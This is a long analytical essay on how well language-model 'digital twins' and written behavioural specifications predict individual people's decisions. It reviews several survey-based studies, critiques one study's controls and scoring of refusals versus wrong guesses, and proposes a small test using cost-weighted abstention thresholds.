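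Toubia and colleagues report 85% for the interview agents, as do Peng and colleagues. Both papers cite the 2024 preprint, whereas Kinzinger and Hartmann cite a version dated 2026, which probably explains the difference.

An advantage of 0.09 over demographics is much larger than the survey record's 0.002, but the two figures come from different tests. Peng and colleagues object that the interview data are not public, so outsiders cannot judge how much the interviews overlapped with the test questions. If someone spent ten minutes of the interview describing their church, a model that correctly predicts how often they attend is mostly repeating what they said.

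They also warn against comparing their correlation of 0.197 with the much higher one Park and colleagues report. Park and colleagues calculated theirs across the questions that one person answered, so it partly reflects which statements are popular. Almost everyone agrees more strongly that children should be safe than that taxes should double, and a model can predict that without knowing anything about the person.

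### A German record of everyday life

Kinzinger and Hartmann ran their own test on the German Socio-Economic Panel, which has interviewed households since 1984. They held back 183 questions from the 2023 survey for 500 participants. Three models that anyone can download answered those questions with increasing amounts of information about each person, starting with 38 basic facts. The table shows results for two of the models when they read the person's earlier answers as a dialogue and reasoned before replying.

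| Information | Qwen 3: accuracy | Qwen 3: correlation | Gemma 4: accuracy | Gemma 4: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38 basic facts | 0.717 | 0.299 | 0.748 | 0.362 |
| With 182 more answers | 0.707 | 0.359 | 0.705 | 0.337 |
| With 364 more | 0.735 | 0.468 | 0.755 | 0.454 |
| With 546 more | 0.753 | 0.565 | 0.772 | 0.542 |
| With 728 more | 0.767 | 0.590 | 0.788 | 0.502 |

Across all models and settings, going from the basic facts to the full record raised accuracy by 5.2 percentage points and correlation by 0.22. The rise was less steady than the authors suggest. Adding the first 182 answers lowered Gemma 4's accuracy by four points, so someone who stopped there could have concluded that more detail does harm. Adding the last 182 lowered its correlation.

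The German twins probably did better than the American ones because of the questions they were asked. Only seven of the 183 held-out questions (3.8%) concerned attitudes, values and personality. Many more were about migration, housing and work. The researchers also split the questions at random, so the model often had the person's answers to other questions on the same topic. Knowing a person's other answers about their flat, for example, helps a good deal in predicting whether they rent it. By contrast, Peng and colleagues asked about new situations that the record had not been designed to cover.

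Extra information helped most where the usual answer was wrong. The full record raised accuracy by 8.6 points on the third of questions that were hardest for Qwen 3 without personal information, compared with 2.2 points on the easiest third.

### Content, length or the form of an interview

Park and colleagues' interview agents had more information than the demographic agents, a much longer prompt, and the person's own words. Any of these could explain why the interview agents did better.

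Length alone is an unlikely explanation, because the twins did about as well when Peng and colleagues replaced the 128,000-character record with a summary of about 13,000 characters. Each summary gave results such as a personality score and its rank among other people's scores, instead of the 44 answers it was based on.

In the German study, Kinzinger and Hartmann conclude that the number of answers matters more than which ones the model gets. Questions on which people's answers varied widely were no more useful than questions picked at random. But a larger random selection is also more likely to include something relevant to the test question, so the experiment does not separate the effect of number from that of relevance. Kinzinger and Hartmann note that choosing answers by their relevance might work better.

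The models were more accurate when given a dialogue of questions and answers than when given a prose summary of the same material about a third as long. The difference was 6.2 points for Gemma 4 and 7.2 for Ministral 3, but only 0.8 for Qwen 3, and the choice of form hardly affected correlation. The summary lost some detail. For example, when asked whether she gets annoyed if others take her attention away, one woman chose the lowest of six options, "does not apply at all". The summary stated only that she does not get annoyed, which could describe someone who had chosen any of the lower options.

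Toubia and colleagues also found lower accuracy with summaries. Their twins scored 68.0% with a summary and 71.7% with the full text. Adding the summary to a structured version of the record lowered accuracy from 70.5% to 67.9%, even though nothing had been removed. The summary with rankings may have avoided this loss because it kept the strength of each trait. A specification's author can also show strength by writing "has refused four of the last five" instead of "tends to refuse".

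An interview could still have advantages over any questionnaire, because people can explain their reasons and bring up things the interviewer would not have thought to ask about. One could test this by giving a model either the transcript, a list of the facts in it, or a prose account of equal length, then repeating the comparison without the passages that bear directly on the test questions. If the interview's advantage disappeared in the repeat, it probably came from the relevant content. If the transcript still did better than the list of facts, the person's way of talking would matter too.

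### When the description determines too much

More detail can also make a model's answers fit the description better than the real person's answers do. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) call this over-determination. They built a twin of each of 14,000 respondents to the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. Each description gave the person's country, nine facts about their circumstances, and their ratings of 21 values, such as following rules or caring for nature. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini then answered 15 questions about the person's attitudes and outlook.

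For each question, the researchers used regression to predict the answers from the 31 items in the persona. They did this separately for the people and for each model, and calculated

variance due to the persona = R² × (variance of the answers ÷ variance of people's answers).

R² is the share of the variation in a set of answers that the regression predicts. The second factor puts models on the same scale as people, so a model does not appear strongly determined just because its answers vary little.

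| Source of the answers | Variance due to the persona | Remaining variance | Correlation with the person's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.192 | 0.808 | n/a |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.617 | 0.255 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.468 | 0.147 | 0.26 |

Among real people, about four-fifths of the variation came from things the persona leaves out, such as personal history, mood and careless answering. Careless answering alone cannot explain the gap between people and models. Suchecki and Florès calculate that if it did, more than three-quarters of the variation in a typical human answer would have to be noise.

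A regression trained on people's answers, using the same 31 items, reached a correlation of 0.44 with the individual, so the models also missed or wrongly weighted useful information in the persona.

For example, when asked whether obedience is the most important thing for children to learn, GPT-5-mini relied mainly on the persona's rating for following rules, which accounted for 67% of the predictable variation in its answers. The variance due to the persona was 1.217 for the model, compared with 0.228 for people. The persona produced more variation in the model's answers than the total variation among real respondents. The rating for following rules alone contributed about 0.82, more than three times what the entire persona accounted for among people. Real people who follow rules at work may still want their children to question them.

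The models' answers to different questions were also more strongly correlated than people's are. By one measure, the 15 human answers varied in nearly ten independent ways, and the models' in about five. Asking GPT-5-mini the same question again did not restore the missing variety, because the variance in its answers between runs was only 12% of the variance among people with similar personas.

### What happened when the strongest details were removed

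These figures show which details are associated with which answers, but not how the model would answer without them. To test this, Suchecki and Florès removed the three most influential details for each question and asked GPT-5-mini again, using 1,000 of the personas. For the life satisfaction question, for example, these details were how the person felt about their income, health and main activity. They ran the test twice, once deleting the lines and once replacing the values with "not recorded", to check whether shortening the prompt was enough to change the answers.

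| Measure | Full persona | Lines deleted | "Not recorded" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance due to the persona | 0.427 | 0.230 | 0.219 |
| Answers that differ from the full-persona run | n/a | 52.9% | 54.3% |
| Share of answers in the most common option | 45.1% | 55.0% | 54.8% |

Removing the information changed many more answers than the roughly 30% that change when GPT-5-mini gets exactly the same prompt twice. The two methods gave similar results, so the effect came from the missing information and hardly at all from the length of the prompt.

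With less to go on, the model fell back on common answers more often. It also leaned harder on what was left. The other 28 details had accounted for 0.184 of the variance when the persona was complete, and they accounted for 0.230 after the deletion. This made up for 19% of what the three missing details had contributed:

(0.230 − 0.184) ÷ (0.427 − 0.184) ≈ 0.19.

The results behind these averages varied widely by question. The persona's influence fell to about a tenth of its former level for life satisfaction, but rose to 125% of that level for the question about admitting immigrants of another ethnic group. On the immigration question, openness to new experiences became the strongest predictor, because the model had switched to distinguishing people by another detail plausibly connected to the question.

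Suchecki and Florès interpret this as a failure to recognise ignorance, because nothing in the answers shows that information was missing. But the prompt required the model to choose one of the listed options without explanation, so it could not express doubt. A fairer test would include an option for insufficient evidence.

The experiment suggests how adding detail could make the model portray a more consistent type of person without portraying the actual person more accurately. Suppose a persona states only that Marta cares about nature. The model will probably make her worried about the climate. If the persona adds that she values equality and helping others, the model is more likely to also give her the views on redistribution and immigration that usually go with these values. Her simulated answers become more predictable and consistent. But the real Marta may fly every month to see her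 father and distrust every environmental party, and a list of her values would include neither fact.

This is an inference, because the researchers removed details and never added any. The German results also count against a strong version of it, because more information raised the twins' correlation with the real person to as much as 0.59, while the twins' answers stayed about as varied as people's. Those twins received hundreds of particular facts, whereas the European persona consisted mostly of broad value ratings. A behavioural specification describes general patterns, which makes it more like the value ratings, so its author has more reason to worry about over-determination than someone who supplies a list of facts.

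### Whether twins can replace some of the people in a study

A twin that predicts individuals even moderately well should let researchers question fewer people. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* with 12 of the *Twin-2K-500* experiments. The method they used collects real answers from some participants and predictions for many more. It uses the real answers to correct the twins' average error, and the predictions can then make the estimate more precise.

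In an experiment with two groups, the twins can reduce the variance of the estimate only if they predict which people score unusually high or low within their own group. The variance can fall by a fraction of at most about ρ², where ρ is the correlation between people's departures from their group's average and those of their twins.

The median ρ was 0.028, and ρ was below 0.10 in ten of the 12 experiments. In the framing experiment, people chose between options that the researchers described as either gains or losses. The wording shifted people's responses by 0.76 standard deviations and the twins' responses by 0.94, so the twins reproduced the framing effect. But ρ was 0.003, so the twins' responses gave almost no information about which people were more or less drawn to an option than others who read the same wording.

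The highest ρ was 0.260, which would reduce the variance by 6.7%, the same effect as questioning about 7% more people. Recruiting a tenth fewer participants than planned would require a ρ above √0.1, or about 0.32, and none of the 12 experiments reached that.

These twins ran on GPT-4.1-mini, an old model, and people's answers to a single question are unreliable, which lowers ρ. Wang and colleagues therefore tried newer models and fuller descriptions, and added a study of what Democrats and Republicans believe about each other, where a person's party should be informative. These changes improved some results but did not reliably reduce the number of people needed.

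### Whether an assistant is the wrong model to ask

All the twins so far ran on assistants, meaning models trained to follow instructions and give helpful replies. In the dissertation *User Simulation via Language Models*, Kang (2026) argues that many of the reported failures come from telling an assistant to play a person.

The argument starts from how companies train these models. A base model learns to continue text written by an enormous number of people, so it can write in many voices. Further training turns it into an assistant and rewards a clear, cooperative and well-informed voice. This suppresses the vagueness, inconsistency and lack of interest that real people often show. On this view, we should expect the twins to know a lot about African countries, because each twin is an assistant pretending to be somebody else.

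Kang gives base models life stories instead of lists of traits. A base model writes the stories in reply to open requests such as "Tell me about yourself". Kang then matches the stories to the demographics of a real sample, places one before each survey question, and lets the base model continue the text. The answers came closer to the spread of opinion in Pew Research Center surveys than those produced with other ways of describing a person. When given longer, more consistent stories written as interviews, the models also reproduced the exaggerated ideas that American partisans have of each other.

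This is good evidence about groups, but it does not show that the method predicts individuals. The life stories are invented, so there is no real person whose later answers could be checked against them. That check matters because, as the framing experiment shows, twins can reproduce a group's behaviour almost perfectly and still fail to distinguish its members.

Assistant training may well make a twin blander than its original, but the information available about the person seems to matter at least as much. Peng and colleagues built twins on Centaur, a model that other researchers had trained on people's choices in psychology experiments, and these did worse than twins built on GPT-4.1. Peng and colleagues suspect that the prompt format or the older model underlying Centaur may explain this. The German twins also ran on assistant models, and they reached the highest correlations of any study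 here that compared answers across people.

A direct test would give a real person's life narrative to both a base model and the assistant made from it, then score both against that person's own answers. Even if the base model scored higher, it would be poor at following an instruction such as "draft a polite refusal". Kang proposes having a base model generate what a person might say while an assistant supervises it. Similarly, one model could predict the person's decision and another could write the letter conveying it.

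### What to include, leave out and test

The most useful details are what the person has said or done in matters like the one in question, with the strength and the exceptions left in. Compare two entries for an invented user:

- "Values her independence and dislikes committees."
- "Has declined four of five committee invitations since 2023, usually within a day. Accepted the one at her daughter's school."

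The shorter entry could lead the model to refuse everything on her behalf. The longer one gives it a rate, a habit and a reason to hesitate when the invitation comes from the school. It is also specific enough for her to correct if it is wrong.

Broad values need more care. If the record shows only that a person cares about nature, a model asked whether she would pay more to travel by train is likely to answer yes too confidently. The author should add evidence of how she actually travels, or leave the value out of the prompt for that question. The same applies to age, class and nationality when they would only give the model a basis for guessing. They belong in the description when they limit what the person can do, for example because she lives on a pension or needs a visa.

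A good baseline for longer descriptions is a short list of demographic facts, because such a list did nearly as well as a book-length record in the largest American study. One way to compare them is to ask the same held-out questions with no information, with the short list, and with successively longer descriptions. The first additions in the German study did not improve accuracy on average, so it is worth trying at least one much longer version before deciding that length doesn't help.

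The most informative questions are those that the person answers unusually, since a model can get the others right without any description. With only one user, there is no correlation across people to calculate, so these questions are the best available sign that the model has learned something about the individual. With many users, the spread of the answers is also worth checking. If the twins' answers vary much less than those of the people they represent, the twins are giving generic answers. If the answers vary as much but correlate poorly with the real ones, the twins are probably caricatures.

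The masking experiment is also easy to repeat on a small scale by removing the entry closest in meaning to the question, asking again, and allowing "not enough information" as an answer. If the model uses another entry instead and answers just as firmly, the description is producing a character, and the model's predictions about the real person deserve less trust than their confident wording suggests.

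## Testing whether the specification improves predictions or only makes the model answer

A specification can raise a model's score by improving its predictions or by leading it to predict when it would otherwise have declined. Either effect raises the score on the scale in *Beyond Recall*, because a wrong guess about the right person scores 2 and a refusal scores 1. If an assistant answers someone's letters, that person wants better predictions but may be worse off with more guesses. A useful test therefore has to measure the two effects separately.

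### What a gain meant in the main study

When the model received both the facts and the specification, 55.0% of the 351 questions about the nine low-baseline people moved up at least one category on the scale. The table shows which categories they moved to.

| Change from no context to facts and specification | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| From "refuses or off-base" to "wrong prediction" | 33.3% |
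| From "refuses or off-base" to "right domain wrong outcome" | 12.3% |
| From "refuses or off-base" to 4 or 5 | 5.7% |
| From "wrong prediction" to "right domain wrong outcome" | 2.0% |
| From 2 or 3 to 4 | 1.7% |
| No change of category | 38.2% |
| Down | 6.8% |

Three-fifths of the improvements were moves from no usable answer to a wrong one. Only 7.4% of all the answers rose to 4 or more, where the model gets at least the general direction right. Gulaya rounds the judges' average score down to assign a category, so an answer averaging 2.8 counts as a wrong prediction, and some of the 33.3% were better than that label suggests. Even so, his summary overstates the gain by describing a rise of one category as a move from "wrong prediction" to "general direction correct". On his scale that move is a rise of two categories, and 0.3% of the answers made it.

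The facts alone produced nearly as many large improvements. Across all 14 people, 12.5% of answers rose by two or more categories when the model received the facts, and 13.0% when it received the facts and the specification. Among the nine low-baseline people, the average score was 2.35 with the facts and 2.44 with both. Hamerton and Yung Wing account for more than three-quarters of that small difference, and for the other seven people the specification added about 0.02 of a point on average. (These last two results follow from the printed scores.)

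The model also almost stopped hedging. Gulaya counted a response as hedging if it contained a refusal phrase anywhere, such as a statement that the model could not confirm something. Hedging fell from 41.2% of responses without context to 0.4% with facts and the specification. The share of responses that opened with such a phrase fell from 28.8% to zero.

He credits the specification with this change, but the model was also given the facts. In a separate audit, he found 292 refusals among answers without context and only 20 among answers with facts alone. If the two counts cover similar numbers of questions, the facts alone removed most of the refusals.

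Less hedging is an improvement only if the answers are accurate enough to justify the extra confidence. With facts and the specification, answers about the low-baseline people still averaged between "wrong prediction" and "right domain wrong outcome", but they almost never included a warning that they might be wrong. A user reading a prediction about Ebers would have lost the only sign that it was a guess.

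### Why stricter scoring of refusals does not settle the matter

Gulaya argues that the true lift is probably larger than the 0.89 he reports. The judges were supposed to give refusals a score of 1, but they did not always do so. Of 192 refusals about low-baseline people, 9.4% scored 2 or more and 3.1% scored 3 or more, often because the model had recited related facts before declining. Longer answers also tended to score higher when the model had no context. Since most refusals occurred without context, these errors raised the baseline more than they raised the scores with a specification.

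When the model replied that the facts did not cover the case of Seacole's delirious patient, the five judges disagreed about how much credit an honest abstention deserves. The average score of 2.80 hides the spread: one judge gave the reply a 5, two gave it a 3, one a 2 and one a 1.

The argument about bias assumes that a refusal deserves a 1 and a wrong prediction deserves a 2. It is sound if that ranking is right, but it cannot justify the ranking. Correcting the judges would make them apply the scale more faithfully, but it would not show that a wrong prediction is better for the user than a refusal.

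How refusals are ranked against wrong predictions also matters more than correcting the refusals' scores. The refusals in the audit averaged 1.27, so scoring them all at 1 would lower their average by about a quarter of a point. If refusals and wrong predictions were ranked equally, the 33.3% of answers that moved from refusal to wrong prediction would count as unchanged, and the share that improved would fall from 55.0% to 21.7%. If wrong predictions were ranked below refusals, most of that 33.3% would count as losses. A few would not, because the lowest category also includes answers about the wrong person or matter, although refusals made up about 93% of the responses that scored exactly 1.

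### Putting a price on a wrong answer

A better score would let the cost of a mistake depend on the task. Give the model 1 point for a right answer and 0 for abstaining, and take away *c* points for a wrong one. If the chance of being right is *p*, the expected score from answering is

*p* − *c*(1 − *p*).

This is above zero, and so better than abstaining, only if

*p* > *c*/(1 + *c*).

| Cost of a wrong answer, *c* | Chance of being right needed before answering |
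|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state such a threshold in their instructions, so that a model has a rule for when to guess. They state a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but the formula gives 3, as *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) points out. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) applies the same kind of rule to commercial systems that answer from retrieved documents, with a penalty of 4 and therefore a threshold of 80%. The systems are not told the penalty, so the score measures how readily they abstain in ordinary use. Gulaya's prompt also had no instruction about when to abstain, so anyone could rescore his published answers in this way.

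On his scale, a wrong prediction scores one point more than a refusal, and a perfect answer scores four points more. This is equivalent to setting *c* at −0.25, so a guess always scores higher than a refusal, however unlikely it is to be right.

Suppose the assistant drafts Hamerton's reply to the invitation to organise an exhibition, and he reads the draft before it goes out. If the draft wrongly accepts, he loses a minute deleting it. A good draft might save him four minutes, so *c* is about 0.25 and the assistant should write a draft if it has a better than 20% chance of guessing his decision. Now suppose the assistant sends the reply without showing him. A wrong acceptance commits him to months of work or forces him to withdraw publicly. If he considers that nine times as bad as a correct reply is good, the assistant needs to be at least 90% sure of his decision.

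The transitions in the main study give a rough idea of how the model would do under this rule. When the model received facts and the specification, 51.3% of all answers about low-baseline people left the lowest category. If only scores of 4 or more count as right, about 11% of those new answers were right, and giving them would be worthwhile only if the penalty for a wrong answer were less than an eighth of the value of a right one. If "right domain wrong outcome" also counts as right, the figure rises to 35%, still far below 90%, and *c* could be as high as 0.54. The draft for Hamerton would be worth writing under this looser definition but not under the stricter one.

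These figures treat all the new answers alike. A model that could tell its good predictions from its bad ones would give the good ones and abstain on the rest. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), which uses an equivalent rule for short factual questions, makes clear that the rule gives a model an incentive to abstain but doesn't ensure that it can estimate its own chance of being right. A specification could make that estimate harder, since it supplies a plausible reason for almost any prediction.

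Telling the model the rule doesn't guarantee that it will follow it, either. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* tests models with penalties of 1, 3 and 4 points and with several wordings of the same threshold. One wording deducts 3 points for an error and gives none for "I don't know". Another deducts nothing for an error but gives 0.75 of a point for "I don't know". Under both, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 75%, so a model that follows the rule should abstain on the same questions, while one that merely becomes cautious when it reads about penalties may not.

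An assistant can also ask Hamerton, which is better than staying silent. If asking is worth *a* points, the threshold becomes (*a* + *c*)/(1 + *c*). If asking is worth half as much as a correct prediction, the assistant should be 60% sure before drafting and 95% sure before sending. If he is travelling and cannot reply, *a* falls towards zero.

### Giving the model someone else's specification

Counting wrong answers and abstentions separately does not show why the right answers increased. The cause may be the specification's information about the person, or merely the presence of a long, confidently written document. The wrong-specification control is meant to distinguish between these causes by substituting a stranger's specification.

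Gulaya ran the control on 13 people without any facts. He left out Hamerton, whose control used Franklin's specification and is reported separately. He paired each person once with a culturally distant stranger, such as Equiano for Ebers, and once with a randomly chosen one.

The person's own specification raised the average score by 0.35 compared with no context. A random stranger's raised it by 0.15, and a distant stranger's lowered it by 0.25. Gulaya concludes that the gain comes from content that matches the person.

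Part of this evidence is strong. The right specification did better than the distant stranger's for every one of the 13 people, although for Yung Wing the difference was only 0.02. Each version of the control used the same 13 documents once each, so the distant strangers' specifications did poorly because of whom they were paired with, not because they were badly written. Hong and colleagues found a milder version of this effect with scrambled user profiles, which kept only some of the true profiles' influence.

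Gulaya makes the distant pairing his headline result because he considers its negative figure "stronger evidence of the content effect". But a conquistador's principles can make predictions about a nurse worse even if the nurse's own specification isn't particularly accurate. The random pairing, which he calls the standard control, is the fairer comparison, and there the right specification leads by only 0.20. He also writes that the right specification "consistently outperforms", but the random stranger's specification scored higher for seven of the 13 people.

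### The result where the model knows least

Specifications are supposed to be most useful for people the model has little information about. The table gives the change from no context for the eight low-baseline people in the control, and averages calculated from the per-person figures.

| Person | Right specification | Random stranger's | Distant stranger's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ebers | +0.52 | +0.79 | +0.30 |
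| Sunity Devee | +1.24 | +0.53 | +0.27 |
| Fukuzawa | +0.68 | +0.86 | +0.26 |
| Bernal Díaz | +0.57 | +0.69 | +0.09 |
| Bābur | +0.15 | +0.76 | −0.59 |
| Seacole | +0.71 | −0.10 | −0.34 |
| Keckley | +0.58 | +0.14 | −0.49 |
| Yung Wing | +0.34 | +0.39 | +0.32 |
| **Average of these eight** | **+0.60** | **+0.51** | **−0.02** |
| **Average of the five better-known people** | **−0.04** | **−0.41** | **−0.60** |

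For the eight low-baseline people, a random stranger's specification produced about 85% of the gain that the right one did, and it beat the right one for five of them. The right specification had its clearest advantage among the five better-known people. On average, it left their scores about the same, while the stranger's lowered them by 0.41. So across all 13 people, much of the difference between the right and random specifications comes from the wrong one lowering scores for people the model already had information about.

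The evidence that correct content drives the gain is therefore weakest for the people for whom it matters most. The difference between +0.60 and +0.51 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.33 to +0.51, calculated from the eight pairs of figures. The claim may still be true, since the data are consistent with a large advantage for the right specification as well as with none.

Gulaya offers two explanations for the success of random strangers' specifications. One is a floor effect: when the baseline is close to 1, almost any change in score is an increase, so a document that prompts the model to guess will appear to help. This explains why a wrong specification can score above no context, but not why the right one often failed to score above the wrong one, since both started from the same baseline. Ebers's score rose to 1.54 with his own specification and to about 1.81 with a random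 stranger's.

The floor effect must also have contributed to the right specification's gain. If a stranger's document gains half a point by getting the model to answer, the right document probably gains something this way too, and only the remainder reflects what it says about the person. For Ebers, the stranger's document may even have been better at getting the model to answer, because his own contains the warnings against overclaiming that led the model to decline.

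Gulaya's other explanation is chance overlap, as when Sunity Devee's principles led the model to predict correctly that Cortés would refuse help on the temple steps. People often act alike for very different reasons, but he estimates that such coincidences occur on only roughly 5% to 10% of questions. If they were equally common for the low-baseline people, and each one raised the score by the maximum four points, from a refusal to a perfect prediction, they would add at most 0.40 to the average. That leaves at least 0.11 of the 0.51 unexplained, and realistically much more.

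Bābur's result is worth checking for another reason. The model's answers about Bābur averaged about 2.52 with a random stranger's specification, 1.91 with his own, and 2.05 with the long extract from his memoir. It would be strange if a stranger's principles were a better guide to Bābur than his own words. Reading those 39 answers would show whether the model predicted better, guessed more often, or was scored incorrectly.

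Each person was paired with only one random stranger's specification, so a single lucky or unlucky pairing can decide the result. With 13 specifications available, a tester could try all 12 of the others on each person and see where the right one ranks. If content about the individual matters, the right specification should rank first or close to first for most people.

A harder control would use the specification of someone similar to Seacole, such as another nurse from the same country and decade. A random stranger differs from her in occupation, religion and century, so her specification may outperform the stranger's just by describing her type of person well. To outperform the similar nurse's, it would need details that distinguish Seacole from others like her.

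### Whether the model notices a mismatch

A wrong specification does less damage if the model recognises it. Gulaya classified 587 responses to wrong specifications and found that the model flagged the mismatch in 60.6% of them. In another 36.5%, the model applied the wrong person's principles, usually with poor results. The remaining 3% were hedged or ambiguous.

He uses the 60.6% to argue that the model keeps hedging when the specification is wrong, and concludes that only correct content removes hedging. But the figure comes from 587 responses, of which 507 came from the random pairings and 80 were about Hamerton with Franklin's specification. None came from the distant pairings that lowered scores by 0.25. The figure also counts responses that point out a mismatch, which is not the same measure as the earlier fall in hedging, because a response can point out a mismatch and still make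 a prediction. The random pairings raised the average score despite the flagged mismatches.

In the example of Seacole's patient, the model detected that the specification didn't fit Seacole. It contrasted the document's Spanish conquest setting with her own life and declined to apply it. Gulaya names Bābur as the source of this specification in one place, but this is probably a slip. He names Bernal Díaz in the full list of pairings and in the discussion of the response, and the Spanish conquest fits Díaz, not the founder of the Mughal empire.

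Gulaya reports a drop of 3.60 points on this question, but he compares the stranger's specification alone with Seacole's own specification plus all the facts. Seacole's specification alone scored 4.20 and the stranger's scored 1.40, so the like-for-like drop was 2.80 points.

The model could reject that document because it knew when and where Seacole lived. The specifications contained no names, but in another response the model identified the person behind one as "almost certainly Bābur". To detect a mismatch this way, the model must recognise the named subject, the person in the document, or both. Gulaya acknowledges that he did not establish whether the model used its prior knowledge or noticed an inconsistency within the specification.

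For a private person, the model usually has neither a known biography nor a difference in historical period to show that a specification belongs to someone else. Suppose an assistant confuses two customers of the same bank, both accountants in their forties, and loads one's specification while writing for the other. Nothing in the specification would reveal the mistake, so the model would probably apply the wrong principles and write just as confidently as it would with the right ones.

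One of the study's own examples supports this worry. The model had to predict how Ebers, about whom it had little information, would relate a teacher's self-sacrifice to a school's success. It was given Equiano's specification instead of Ebers's, and that specification condemns institutions built on greed. Gulaya says the model detected the mismatch and declined. But in the excerpt he prints, the model's only objection is that the specification doesn't cover the topic. It then applies Equiano's principle to conclude that a teacher's sacrifice cannot fix a system built on avarice. Nothing in the excerpt indicates that the model identified these as another man's views, so the true detection rate may be lower than 60.6%.

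The labels that models quoted support the same conclusion. Models cited one of the specification's numbered principles or predictions in 78.6% of responses when the specification was right and in 50.0% when it was wrong. When it was wrong, they sometimes cited it to reject it and sometimes relied on it.

Most real errors will be smaller than a swapped document. A specification may be correct except for one pattern that the program inferred from a bad month, or one that the person has outgrown. A tester can estimate the effect of such errors by planting a few false entries in a correct specification, such as "never lends money to relatives" for someone who often does, and asking questions that depend on them. The model will rarely be able to detect that these entries are false. The change in predictions from each false entry shows how much damage an unnoticed error could do.

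### A minimum test

The following test is small enough for one person and one model, and it separates better predictions from more frequent ones.

1. Write at least 40 questions about decisions the person has made that do not appear in the specification or the facts. Include some questions that nobody could answer from the record, so that abstaining is sometimes correct.
2. Put each question to the model with no context, with the facts alone, with the right specification alone, and with each of several strangers' specifications. Make at least one of the strangers resemble the person in age, work and background.
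3. Repeat the facts condition with the right specification added, and again with a stranger's. Gulaya's main test combined facts and specification, but he never ran a wrong-specification control on that combination.
4. Sort every answer into right, wrong or abstained, and report the three counts for each condition before calculating any average.
5. Choose *c* for the intended use and calculate the score. Do this before looking at the results, because a convenient value is easy to find afterwards.
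6. Ask people to check a sample of the answers from every condition, without telling them which is which.

Comparing facts alone with facts plus the right specification shows whether the specification adds anything to what the assistant already has. Comparing the right specification with the strangers' specifications shows whether any improvement comes from its content. A test that omits either comparison can make a useless specification look valuable.

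The table shows hypothetical counts for an invented user, Nadia, on 40 questions. To keep it short, it includes only three conditions, with every right answer scored 5 on Gulaya's scale, every wrong answer 2 and every abstention 1.

| Context | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Average on the 1–5 scale | Total if *c* = 0.25 | Total if *c* = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 6 | 30 | 1.55 | 2.5 | −50 |
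| A stranger's specification | 6 | 28 | 6 | 2.30 | −1.0 | −246 |
| Nadia's specification | 14 | 22 | 4 | 2.95 | 8.5 | −184 |

On the five-point scale the stranger's specification looks like a clear improvement over nothing. It actually produced two more right answers and 22 more wrong ones, which lowers the total even when mistakes are cheap. Nadia's own specification gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the stranger's, so its content helps whatever the value of *c*. Whether she should use it is a separate matter. Compared with no context, it added ten right answers and 16 wrong ones, so it is worthwhile only if

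10 > 16*c*,

that is, if a mistake costs less than 0.625 of what a right answer is worth. She could use it for drafts that she reads, but not for letters the assistant sends unseen.

If the specification fails under the higher penalty for wrong answers, the tester can rerun the test with the threshold stated in the prompt: "Predict what Nadia would do only if you are at least 90% sure. Otherwise say what you would need to ask her." In a good result, the model would keep most of the 14 right answers and replace most of the 22 wrong ones with questions. If it drops the same share of right and wrong answers, its confidence does not distinguish between them, and a stricter instruction will not help.

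People should do some of the judging, because models wrote and scored everything in the main study. Gulaya agrees that this is a priority, and that only the person described can confirm that a specification has kept what matters to them. Two people who know nothing about the specification could each classify 60 answers against what Nadia did. If they agree with each other and with the model judges, the model judges can score the rest. If they often disagree with the models about what counts as an abstention, the categories need rewording before anyone relies on the totals.

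Nadia is the best judge for questions whose true answer nobody wrote down. She should answer them before she reads any prediction, since a flattering account of her reasons may persuade her that it is correct. She should also answer some of them again a few weeks later, because a model cannot fairly be expected to match her more closely than she matches herself. Toubia and colleagues repeated their survey questions and found that people are not perfectly consistent. She can also set *c* by marking which wrong predictions would only have annoyed her and which would have done her real harm if the assistant had acted on them.
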